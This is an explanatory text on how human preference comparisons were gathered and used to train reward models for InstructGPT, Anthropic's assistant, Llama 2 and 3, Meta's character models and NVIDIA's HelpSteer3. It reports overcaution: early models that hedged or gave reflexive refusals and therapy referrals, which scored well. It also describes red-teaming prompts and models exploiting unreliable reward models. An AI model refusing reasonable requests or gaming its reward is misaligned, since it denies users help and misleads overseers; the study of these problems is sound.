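Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general requests. In nearly half of the prompts, customers asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. In others, they asked it to answer questions, suggest ideas, chat or rewrite something.

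Some prompts were sensitive, so the researchers wanted annotators who could recognise harmful text. They selected about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, using four tests:

| Test | Rough cutoff |
|---|---|
| Flag sensitive prompts and responses | 75% agreement with researchers |
| Rank several responses to a prompt | 75% agreement with researchers |
| Write responses to sensitive prompts | Average mark of 6 out of 7 from researchers |
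| Say for which topics or cultural groups they can identify sensitive speech | None; researchers used their judgement |

The last question was a partial substitute for demographic information, which OpenAI could not legally use in hiring.

Annotators also wrote the earliest prompts, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions. OpenAI used these prompts to train a first version of InstructGPT, which it released to customers. Most later prompts came from people using that version on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying its models, where OpenAI notified them that their data could be used for training. The researchers removed near-duplicates, accepted at most 200 prompts per user and filtered personal information out of the training data. They also split the data by user, so no customer whose prompts appeared in the test set had contributed to training. The reward model's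 training set had 26,584 prompts from customers and 6,623 from annotators.

For each prompt, an annotator rated every response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked the four to nine responses. The interface encouraged ties between similar responses, but the researchers dropped tied pairs before training.

The published guidelines define three goals. A helpful response does what the user intended, in clear language and without rambling. A truthful response does not invent facts or accept a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for instance, the response should explain that she didn't. A harmless response avoids physical, psychological or social harm to people and damage to property or the environment. In borderline cases, annotators were to choose the response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

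Under these guidelines, annotators in the final evaluation usually put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Annotators producing the training data put helpfulness first. The researchers postponed deciding when a model should refuse, partly because a model might learn to reject innocent requests too. As a result, InstructGPT followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm. The training labels contributed to this problem, which the final evaluation could measure.

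The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, from the same vendors but without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening was mainly meant to find people who noticed sensitive content, so the lower agreement among screened annotators doesn't show that it was useless. The second group produced no training data and may have judged easier items.

Ranking can reduce agreement by making the task more demanding. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators at Google chose the best of five summaries, then switched to a new interface where they ranked as many of the top summaries as they wanted. Average kappa for the choice of best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46. Unfamiliarity explains some of the drop. The annotators had used the old interface for at least six months, and kappa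 recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items.

### Why pairs from one prompt belong together

A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, as in the bank example, so InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses gave six to 36 pairs per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model then overfitted after seeing each pair only once, meaning it learned details of the training examples that didn't help with new ones.

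This happened because pairs from the same ranking share responses. In a ranking of nine responses, each one appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters these pairs across the dataset, so training updates the reward model's parameters up to eight times for the same response. The model can then memorise which responses usually win instead of learning what makes them good.

The solution was to process all of a prompt's pairs together, with the loss

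$$L = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking. All of the pairs now contribute to a single adjustment. Dividing by the number of pairs gives each prompt the same weight, so a prompt with nine responses doesn't count six times as much as one with four.

Batching also saves computation. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once and reuses those scores across all 36 pairs, instead of scoring each response eight times, as it would if the pairs were processed separately. According to the researchers, the change stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on new data.

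### What 73% agreement implies

Agreement of 73% may sound low, but each annotator can be more reliable than that. Suppose that every annotator picks the majority's preferred response with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if they both pick it or both pick the other response:

$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

With $a = 0.84$, this is 0.706 + 0.026, or 73%. An annotator therefore disagrees with the majority on about 16% of items, even though two annotators disagree with each other on 27%.

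The same 73% would also result if annotators all agreed on 46% of the items and guessed on the other 54%, because their guesses would match half the time (46% + 27% = 73%). A result from Stiennon and colleagues helps to distinguish between the two explanations. On items with enough annotations, one annotator matched a researcher 72% of the time, and a majority of three matched 77% of the time. If researchers and annotators all followed the first model, the vote should raise agreement from 72% to about 78%. If they guessed on some items and all agreed on the rest, the vote should make no difference, because a majority of three guesses is no more likely to match the researcher than one guess.

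The result fits the first model much better. However, a vote overrides sincere minority opinions as well as slips, so the calculation can't show how many of the 16% were mistakes. Most items in both the summarisation and InstructGPT projects had only one annotator, and therefore no vote, because the researchers preferred to cover more items for the same money.

### How random errors shrink a reward gap

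Random mistakes also change the scores that a reward model learns. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If 90% of careful annotators prefer response A, the odds are 9 to 1 and the difference should be 2.20.

Now suppose that 20% of labels are reversed at random. A wins when a label correctly favours it or when an error reverses a label for B:

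$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

The data shows a preference of 74 to 26, and the best-fitting gap is $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$, less than half its true size. The effect depends on how strong the preference was:

| True preference | Preference in the labels | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 56 to 44 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75 to 25 | 65 to 35 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90 to 10 | 74 to 26 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
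| 99 to 1 | 79 to 21 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better response still scores higher in every row. As long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed, random errors don't change which response should score higher, but they do limit the gap between the scores. With 20% errors, even a unanimous preference looks like an 80 to 20 split, so the scores of two directly compared responses can't differ by more than 1.39.

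Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, so a developer can't fully compensate by lowering $\beta$, the strength of the drift penalty. Halving $\beta$ would work if all gaps shrank by half. But the true gap for a 99-to-1 preference is about twice that for a 90-to-10 preference, while the learned gap is only 1.3 times as large. The reward model therefore understates how much worse a terrible response is than a weak one.

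More labels with the same error rate would give a more precise estimate of the 74-to-26 split, but would not restore the original preference. A developer who knew that the error rate was 20% could calculate the original preference as $(0.74-0.20)/(1-2\times0.20)=0.90$. In practice, the error rate is hard to know because some apparent errors are differences of opinion.

This helps to explain why, in the 2020 project, removing low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate and removing annotators who often disagreed with others didn't help. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random errors leave that order intact, so a larger noisy dataset can produce a more accurate model than a smaller clean one. Testing accuracy alone would not show whether the gaps between scores had shrunk.

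Shared errors, such as the habit of choosing copied summaries, are more dangerous because they can reverse the order itself.

### Whose preferences did InstructGPT learn?

InstructGPT can be criticised for learning the preferences of about 40 contractors, who worked under instructions from a few researchers. Of the 19 annotators who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. The researchers also had considerable influence, since they selected people who agreed with them, wrote the guidelines and settled difficult cases in a chat room.

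OpenAI instructed annotators to reward responses that acknowledged uncertainty, and the researchers suspect that annotators' preference for cautious answers caused InstructGPT to hedge. For example, when a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately, then listed several factors and outcomes.

Ouyang and colleagues largely accept the objection. They add that the prompts also reflect the interests of OpenAI's customers, who came from a waitlist that began with the company's employees. They reply that they set out to show that a model can be aligned with a particular group for a particular use, and they don't claim to have chosen the right group. They also argue that no model could satisfy everyone, and suggest building models that can adapt to different groups' preferences.

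OpenAI did test a narrower version of the objection, that the model had merely learned the quirks of the people who trained it. Unscreened annotators who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

In a second test, the researchers divided their training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. Guessing would be 50% accurate, so the models' advantage over guessing was about seven-eighths as large for the new annotators.

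Both tests are good evidence against the narrow objection but provide little evidence about the broader one. The new annotators came from the same vendors, and the five groups had all passed the same screening. Only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts involved sensitive content, and about 1% called for a moral judgement. The averages therefore mostly reflect tasks like writing a story or answering a question, where many people may want similar things from a response. On contested topics, a different group of annotators could have produced a noticeably different model. Later projects examined this possibility by collecting comparisons from people in many countries.

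## Repeated rounds of comparisons at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta had annotators write prompts while chatting with a model, whereas most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers. At each turn, the annotators chose between two responses. This process was repeated over many rounds. After each round of training, annotators chatted with the improved model, and their new comparisons were used in the next round.

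### Chatting with the model at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons. An annotator typed a message to a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and saw two responses. The conversation then continued from whichever response the annotator chose. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons.

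Anthropic ran two separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, annotators asked for advice, information or help with writing, and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to get the model to use toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. Anthropic treated that response as the dispreferred one in training.

Anthropic's annotators mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The company hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked one. It told annotators that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

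The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test item, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the other, it gives a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model strongly preferred the wrong explanation. Anthropic's researchers had written both responses themselves, so the problem may be partly that they didn't resemble the model-written text in the training data.

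Another risk is that annotators who judge their own conversations may reward a model for agreeing with them. For this reason, Lambert asks in *Preference Data* whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. A separate judge would avoid this risk, but the conversation could no longer continue in real time.

Anthropic chose its annotators by how well they wrote, assuming that good writers would also be good judges. It opened the task to experienced Mechanical Turk annotators in the United States and found that about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Researchers read some of these people's conversations and kept working with those whose messages were sophisticated and varied. Anthropic also hired people through Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk annotators worked much faster and supplied most of the data.

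Even with this selection, annotators and researchers agreed only 63% of the time on about 320 comparisons, a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. In OpenAI's 2020 project, the two groups agreed 73% to 77% of the time, depending on the comparisons, a kappa of 0.46 to 0.54. Bai and colleagues suspect that their 320 comparisons were unusually hard, because the reward model was also several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. The largest reward model still agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. This is possible because a model trained on many people's choices can average out some of their individual mistakes.

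### Why choosing the worse response backfired

Early in the project, many of Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think the red-teaming rule was partly responsible.

If an annotator picked response B as more harmful than A, Anthropic could easily reverse the label and record A as the better response for training. But the conversation had already continued from B, so the model behaved worse and worse in later turns. The dataset contained many examples of what to avoid but few of a skilful reply to a harmful request, such as explaining the harm and trying to talk the user out of it. A simple refusal was enough to get a high score, so training did little to teach the language model anything better.

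Anthropic partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues also advised other developers to have annotators choose the better response in both tasks. But in early trials, some annotators were confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the least harmful response, and they made mistakes.

### Llama 2's weekly batches

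*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second family of openly released language models, describes a similar process on a larger scale. Meta first paid annotators to write example answers for the model to imitate. It stopped after 27,540 answers because a check of 180 examples suggested that the model's own answers were often just as good. It moved more of the annotation work to comparisons instead.

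Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model. To cover as many different prompts as possible, Meta showed only two responses per prompt, whereas OpenAI had shown four to nine. Annotators also rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, or said they were unsure.

Like Anthropic, Meta collected helpfulness and safety data separately, but its safety annotators chose the better response to their adversarial prompts. They also answered an extra question about whether each response was safe:

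| Safety of the two responses | Share of safety data |
|---|---|
| Only the preferred response is safe | 18% |
| Both are safe | 47% |
| Both are unsafe | 35% |

Meta left out comparisons in which the preferred response was unsafe and the other was safe.

The safety question matters most for the last row, because a comparison alone doesn't show that both responses are unsafe. When Meta added the answers to this question to the reward model's loss, the share of unsafe responses that the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while its accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%.

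Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score if the prompt was likely to draw out an unsafe response or if the safety score was below 0.15. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, but they made up only 55% of all unsafe responses.

Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, as Meta added annotators and they became faster. The total was 1,418,091, almost nine times as many as Anthropic had collected. Annotators began with fairly simple prompts and moved to harder ones, and the average length of a conversation, including the response, nearly doubled. Meta also had each new version of the model answer prompts alongside the previous version, so the next batch of training data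 showed whether the new version was better, at no extra cost.

### Llama 3 and the edited response

Meta collected comparisons for its next family of models in six rounds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It deployed several models after each round, and every pair of responses came from two different models. Some models had particular strengths, such as one with extra training on code. General English made up 82% of the comparisons, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%. Meta doesn't report the total number of comparisons.

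Annotators could now also improve the response they had chosen, either by editing it directly or by telling the model what to change. This produced a ranking of three responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third.

If a user asks for a vegetarian dinner that takes 20 minutes and both models suggest recipes that take an hour, an ordinary comparison records only which slow recipe is better. If the annotator replaces that recipe with a quick one, the reward model also gets an example of a response that meets the request. Editing can therefore help when both responses are poor, which was a problem in Anthropic's red-teaming data. Editing also takes more time than choosing. Meta says only that "a portion" of the data has an edited response, and doesn't report how much these edits improved the reward model.

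### What the companies have disclosed since

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta's most detailed recent account, describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. All were built from Llama 3.1. Llama 2's training had used no data from Meta's users, but this project relied on real conversations, which Meta filtered for privacy and safety. Meta also limited each character to 3% of the sample so that a few popular ones wouldn't dominate.

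Some annotators judged the final response in a recorded conversation, while others chatted with a character and judged its responses turn by turn. They ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were, rewrote poor ones, and answered questions about common faults. Two questions remained in use throughout the project: whether the model had refused a reasonable request, and whether the response repeated a stock phrase or pattern. In a separate task, annotators gently challenged a character to see whether it stayed true to its description, and wrote a better response if both the model's attempts failed.

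Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so annotators' comparisons remained the main source of reward. Of the eight versions Meta released after the public launch, seven increased engagement in week-long tests on random groups of users. But engagement is a narrower goal than helpfulness, because a response can keep someone chatting without being good for them.

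Anthropic has said less. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used human comparisons to train a helpful model, then took the feedback on harmlessness from a model that followed written principles. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic lists safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of its paid workers, and says that its contracts with data platforms include wellness standards. It doesn't explain how annotators now choose between responses or how often they get a new model to test.

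### Why old comparisons lose value

Suppose a model's early responses are often incomplete, so annotators usually prefer the longer of two. A reward model can predict these choices well by favouring length. Training then makes the language model write long, complete responses, and soon both responses in every pair are long. The reward model now has to distinguish good long responses from padded ones, but the old comparisons contain few examples of either. If it still favours length, further training will produce more padding, and only comparisons between the new responses can correct this.

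Anthropic tested whether newer comparisons are worth more. It had collected data from three sources:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several attempts (usually 16), chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with reinforcement learning, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

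Bai and colleagues trained one model on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the starting model and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each source. They used identical training settings for both. Annotators clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

This is the best direct evidence from either company, though freshness may not be the only cause. Anthropic's annotators changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think annotator quality probably improved, so the newer comparisons may also have had better labels. Old comparisons made up a third of the better dataset, so the experiment doesn't show that they are useless.

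Newer comparisons were also harder to predict. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted 74% of test comparisons from the starting model, 70% of those from the best of several attempts, and 67% of those from the weekly models. The model had trained on all three kinds, so lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the drop. It is also harder to choose between two good responses than to spot a bad one.

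Meta saw the same trend in its annotators' answers. As Llama 2 improved, the share of comparisons marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. *Llama 2* also says that a reward model's accuracy can quickly fall when the language model changes, but it cites earlier research for this rather than measuring it. Successive versions of the model improved, but the dataset was also growing rapidly, so their progress doesn't show how much fresh data contributed.

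Meta also found reasons to keep old data. It continued to train its helpfulness and safety reward models on public datasets with responses from other models, because the datasets did no visible harm and might make the reward models more general. When Meta trained one version of Llama 2 only on the best responses from the previous version, the model got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed the problem.

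For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on comparisons from every round but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense because DPO directly changes how likely the model is to write the responses in the data. If the current model would almost never write either response in a pair, training on that pair has little effect on what it does write. A reward model only has to score responses, and examples of bad ones remain useful for that. However, Meta doesn't report a test of this choice.

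Repeating the process has diminishing returns. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations in which a fixed reward model stood in for human judgement. Each round left the language model fewer ways to score well without improving, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. The most reliable method was to restart each round from the original model instead of continuing from the latest one. Anthropic did something similar in 2022 by training a new model each round.

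Even frequent updates don't remove the risk. When Nie and colleagues compared version 12 of Meta's character model with its predecessor, the reward model scored version 12 higher on 70.7% of prompts from users but only 43.7% of those from internal testers. In the test on real users, engagement among people who chatted at all fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that training had pushed the model into areas where the reward model was unreliable. It now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign, so an unusually good score can be a reason to collect new comparisons before training further.

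Keeping repeated rounds on schedule is difficult. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000 and delivering weekly batches over six weeks. The developer has to train on each batch quickly enough to supply an improved model for the next one. Teams that fall behind may have to spend the final weeks collecting comparisons of outputs from models they don't trust.

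### Adding preference strength to the loss

The standard Bradley-Terry loss treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one in the same way. Meta changed this for Llama 2 by adding a margin, $m$, that depends on the strength the annotator reported:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

If the preferred response scores one point more than the other, the loss is 0.31 without a margin, 0.69 with a margin of 1, and 2.13 with a margin of 3. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart until the gap is well above the margin.

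Random label errors shrink score gaps, and margins can partly offset this. When 20% of labels are reversed, a margin of 1 on every label raises the best-fitting gap for a unanimous preference from 1.39 to about 2.15.

*Llama 2* compares two sets of margins with the ordinary loss:

| Reported strength | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy without margin | Accuracy with small margin | Accuracy with large margin |
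|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All comparisons | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The overall gain from margins was at most half a percentage point. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, so the gain amounts to about 70 comparisons at most. It was larger for strong preferences, which Meta considers the most important to get right. But margins also pushed scores towards two extremes, which can make reinforcement learning less stable.

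Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the dataset grew, and Nie and colleagues' reward models don't use one either. Meta still filtered the data by reported strength of preference, keeping only comparisons marked "better" or "significantly better" for reward modelling and DPO. Anthropic had used a milder filter in 2022, which removed only comparisons with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally.

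It isn't clear that filtering helps. When OpenAI removed low-confidence labels from its summarisation data in 2020, its reward model became less accurate. Meta may have had enough data to do without the discarded labels, but it hasn't published a comparison. Filtering also wastes a larger share of the labels as a model improves, because annotators mark more pairs as nearly equal.

### Do people repeat their choices?

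Margins and filters are useful only if reported preference strength is stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used personal information about them and the other didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier judgments.

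| First answer | Same response preferred three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Even participants' slight preferences seem to contain some information. The figure for "slightly better" is close to 50%, whereas they would have picked the same response only about 41% of the time if their second answers had been unrelated to their first. Chance agreement was below 50% because they could also answer "about the same", as they did in 18% of the study's main judgements.

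The difference between strong and slight preferences is plausible but uncertain. With so few comparisons, a gap at least this large would appear about 17% of the time even if both kinds were equally stable. The test also counted only which response people preferred, so it doesn't show whether someone who first said "much better" would say it again.

Partly because of this result, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences. It predicted 72.8% of them, which they describe as approaching the participants' 73.9% consistency. But a model could score considerably higher than 73.9%. As with OpenAI's annotators, two answers may match only about 74% of the time even if each is right 85% of the time. A model that always predicted people's true preferences would then match 85% of their answers.

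### Learning strength from agreement

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, developed a method that needs only the order of preference strengths. It sorts a small group of comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. If $d_1, \dots, d_k$ are the gaps between the preferred and dispreferred responses in that order, the loss is

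$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{d_j}}{e^{d_j}+\dots+e^{d_k}+1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for a gap of zero, so the loss also penalises the model for preferring the wrong response. With a single comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose one of two preferences is strong and the other weak. If the reward model gives the strong one a gap of 2 and the weak one a gap of 1, the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.53. The ordinary loss would be 0.44 in both cases, because the model scores the preferred response higher in every comparison.

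The method can use any sign of strength. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three on MultiPref, a public dataset with four annotations per comparison, and measured the results on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models:

| Sign of strength | Result compared with the ordinary loss |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 percentage points higher |
| Strength reported by the annotator ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points higher, which could easily be chance |
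| Time taken to answer | Poor |

The method matched the ordinary loss using about 30% fewer comparisons when agreement was the signal. Response time may have failed because annotators also had to explain their choices, which made it a poor measure of how easily they had decided. Reported strength was also at a disadvantage because it had only two levels, and the method can learn only from groups that contain both.

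The results suggest that agreement among several people is a better measure of strength than one person's report. But Kaufmann and colleagues didn't use these reward models to train a language model, so the benefit for an assistant is unknown. A developer who buys one annotation per comparison would also have to buy four to measure agreement this way, which would cost far more than a 30% reduction in comparisons would save. A project that already collects several annotations per item, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3, would get the extra information for free.

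## Specialist annotators in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA published HelpSteer3-Preference in March 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use. It contains 40,476 comparisons, each based on three to five annotations. Wang and colleagues reprint the full guidelines and describe every step from choosing prompts to determining the final label, which Anthropic and Meta have not done for their recent projects.

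The previous dataset in the series, HelpSteer2-Preference, had 9,125 comparisons, all in English and none about programming. Many real requests need more specialised knowledge. A general annotator may not know whether a C++ program works or whether a Korean letter sounds polite. NVIDIA therefore divided the new dataset into four parts and used different annotators for each:

| Part | Comparisons | Source of prompts | Requirement for annotators | Most common locations |
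|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | No specialist requirement | US 57%, UK 17% |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) | 4,918 | WildChat | Degree in a relevant subject | US 59%, UK 17% |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Work experience in software engineering | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Fluency in the language | China 13%, South Korea 7% |

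### Prompts and responses

WildChat and ShareGPT are public collections of conversations between real users and ChatGPT. WildChat has about a million conversations, collected up to April 2024, and ShareGPT has about 90,000, collected up to April 2023. NVIDIA sampled prompts from each by stratified sampling, which means dividing a collection into groups and drawing items from every group. It grouped WildChat prompts by topic and complexity, and ShareGPT prompts by programming language or natural language.

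Programming and natural languages kept roughly the shares they had in ShareGPT, so the rarer ones have little data. Python makes up 38% of the code comparisons, but only about 90 involve Bash. About 170 comparisons are in Indonesian, compared with more than 2,400 in Chinese.

NVIDIA generated the responses with 17 models of 2 billion to 340 billion parameters, and always paired responses from two different models. It also replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies in each conversation with replies from these models. This can make a conversation incoherent, for instance if a user asks for more detail on "the second option" and the new reply offers no options. NVIDIA read about 100 conversations before annotation began and judged such problems rare.

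### Routing and entry requirements

Scale AI supplied the annotators for the General, STEM and Code parts, and the translation company Translated supplied those for the Multilingual part. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions contributed. With three to five annotations per item, each person provided about 19 to 32 of the published annotations on average. NVIDIA therefore had much less evidence about each annotator than OpenAI had about its 40 contractors.

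Under the guidelines, annotators flagged misrouted tasks instead of rating them. General annotators flagged any task that required them to write or understand non-trivial code, and annotators of English items flagged tasks that required fluency in another language. A task with only a few foreign words, such as "Can you speak French, mon ami?", still counted as English.

The annotators also flagged requests for medical, legal or financial advice, for copyrighted text and for unsafe content. A reward model trained on this dataset therefore learns little about how an assistant should answer someone who describes symptoms or asks about a contract.

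Annotators could use a search engine to check facts, but NVIDIA prohibited them from using language models. If an annotator asks a chatbot which response is better, the resulting label looks like a human judgment but records the chatbot's choice. Both vendors took measures against this, though Wang and colleagues don't describe the measures or report how many annotators broke the rule.

NVIDIA didn't ask general annotators to label any of the specialist items, so it is unknown how much the entry requirements improved the labels.

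### How annotators compared two responses

Annotators first rated each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and explained the helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words. They then compared the two responses on the scale used in the car example, which runs from −3 to +3 with no zero. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that forcing a choice was meant to make annotators look harder at small differences.

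Under the guidelines, "slightly better" means that the helpfulness ratings differ by at most one point, and "much better" requires a difference of at least two. Annotators should choose the better response by helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length should only break ties, in favour of the shorter response.

Annotators had to judge mistakes by their seriousness rather than their number. Suppose a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response says Spain won on 13 July in Munich, which gets the date and the city wrong. The other says England won on 14 July in Berlin, which gets only the winner wrong. The first response is better because it correctly names the winner, which is what the user asked for.

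Annotators could answer "neither response is valid" if both responses were too poor to compare usefully. A single such answer removed the item from the dataset.

Annotators also had to write a justification of 10 to 50 words for each comparison. Words related to correctness appear in 62% of the justifications for STEM items and 49% overall. The justifications help readers understand a choice, but they have not proved very useful for training. In an experiment on the previous dataset, a model trained to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1% on a test of reward models, while a similar model trained only to choose scored 90.0%.

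### From several annotations to one label

NVIDIA consolidated the annotations by keeping the three that were closest together. If these three spanned more than two points, it discarded the item. Otherwise it averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number:

| Annotations | Three closest | Spread | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, −1, −3 | 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 1.67 | Label 2: the second response is better |
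| 1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 2 | 0.33 | Label 0: published, but not used to train reward models |
| −3, 1, 3 | −3, 1, 3 | 6 | None | Discarded |

The rule can treat similar disagreements very differently. In the first row, two of the five annotators preferred the first response, one of them strongly, and the average of all five answers is only 0.2, yet the label records a clear preference for the second response. In the middle row, two of three annotators preferred the second response and no annotator had a strong preference, but the item is excluded from training.

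The spread limit also has no effect on items with five annotations. At least three of the five answers must favour the same response, and answers that favour the same response differ by at most two points, so these answers always fall within the limit. Even 3, 3, 3, −3, −3, where annotators disagree strongly and split almost evenly, becomes a label of 3. The limit therefore removes only items with three or four annotations, and collecting more annotations makes it less strict.

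### Why filtering raises kappa

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a quadratic weighted kappa, which can be written as

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average squared gap between two annotators' answers on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared gap that chance would produce if the annotators gave each answer just as often but without regard to the item. If $D_o$ is 1 and $D_e$ is 8, kappa is 0.875.

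The kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference describes the filtered data, and NVIDIA doesn't report a figure for the raw annotations. For the previous dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report kappa at each stage:

| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All annotations | 0.489 |
| After keeping the three closest and discarding items with a wide spread | 0.843 |
| After also excluding items with a label of 0 | 0.878 |

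Most of the increase follows directly from the filter, which removes the largest gaps from $D_o$ but leaves $D_e$ large. Even random answers can appear reliable after this filtering. If three annotators each pick one of the six answers at random, 60 of the 216 possible combinations have a spread of two or less. Among these, $D_o$ is 1.47 and $D_e$ is 8.6, which gives a kappa of 0.83.

NVIDIA's annotators reached a raw kappa of 0.489, clearly above the value of about zero that random answers would have produced. But their kappa is close to the 0.43 that Dsouza and Kovatchev measured among graduate students with open guidelines.

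The comparison between the two NVIDIA datasets is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues compare their 0.890 with 0.878 for the previous dataset. The 0.878 excludes items labelled 0, but they state that their own analysis includes them. If so, 0.843 is the fairer figure to compare with 0.890.

### Two vendors, two patterns of answers

In the three parts that Scale AI annotated, the most common labels are near −2 and +2, while in the Multilingual part, which Translated annotated, the labels cluster around 0.

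Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the two responses were more often about equally good. These prompts came from ShareGPT, whose users were writing to weaker models and may have kept their requests simple.

Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Scale AI also annotated HelpSteer2-Preference, where the labels cluster around 0. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their labels have two peaks. Scale AI may have changed its training between the projects, and coding responses may differ more in quality because a program can fail completely. NVIDIA could find out by sending the same few hundred items to both vendors, but it doesn't report doing so.

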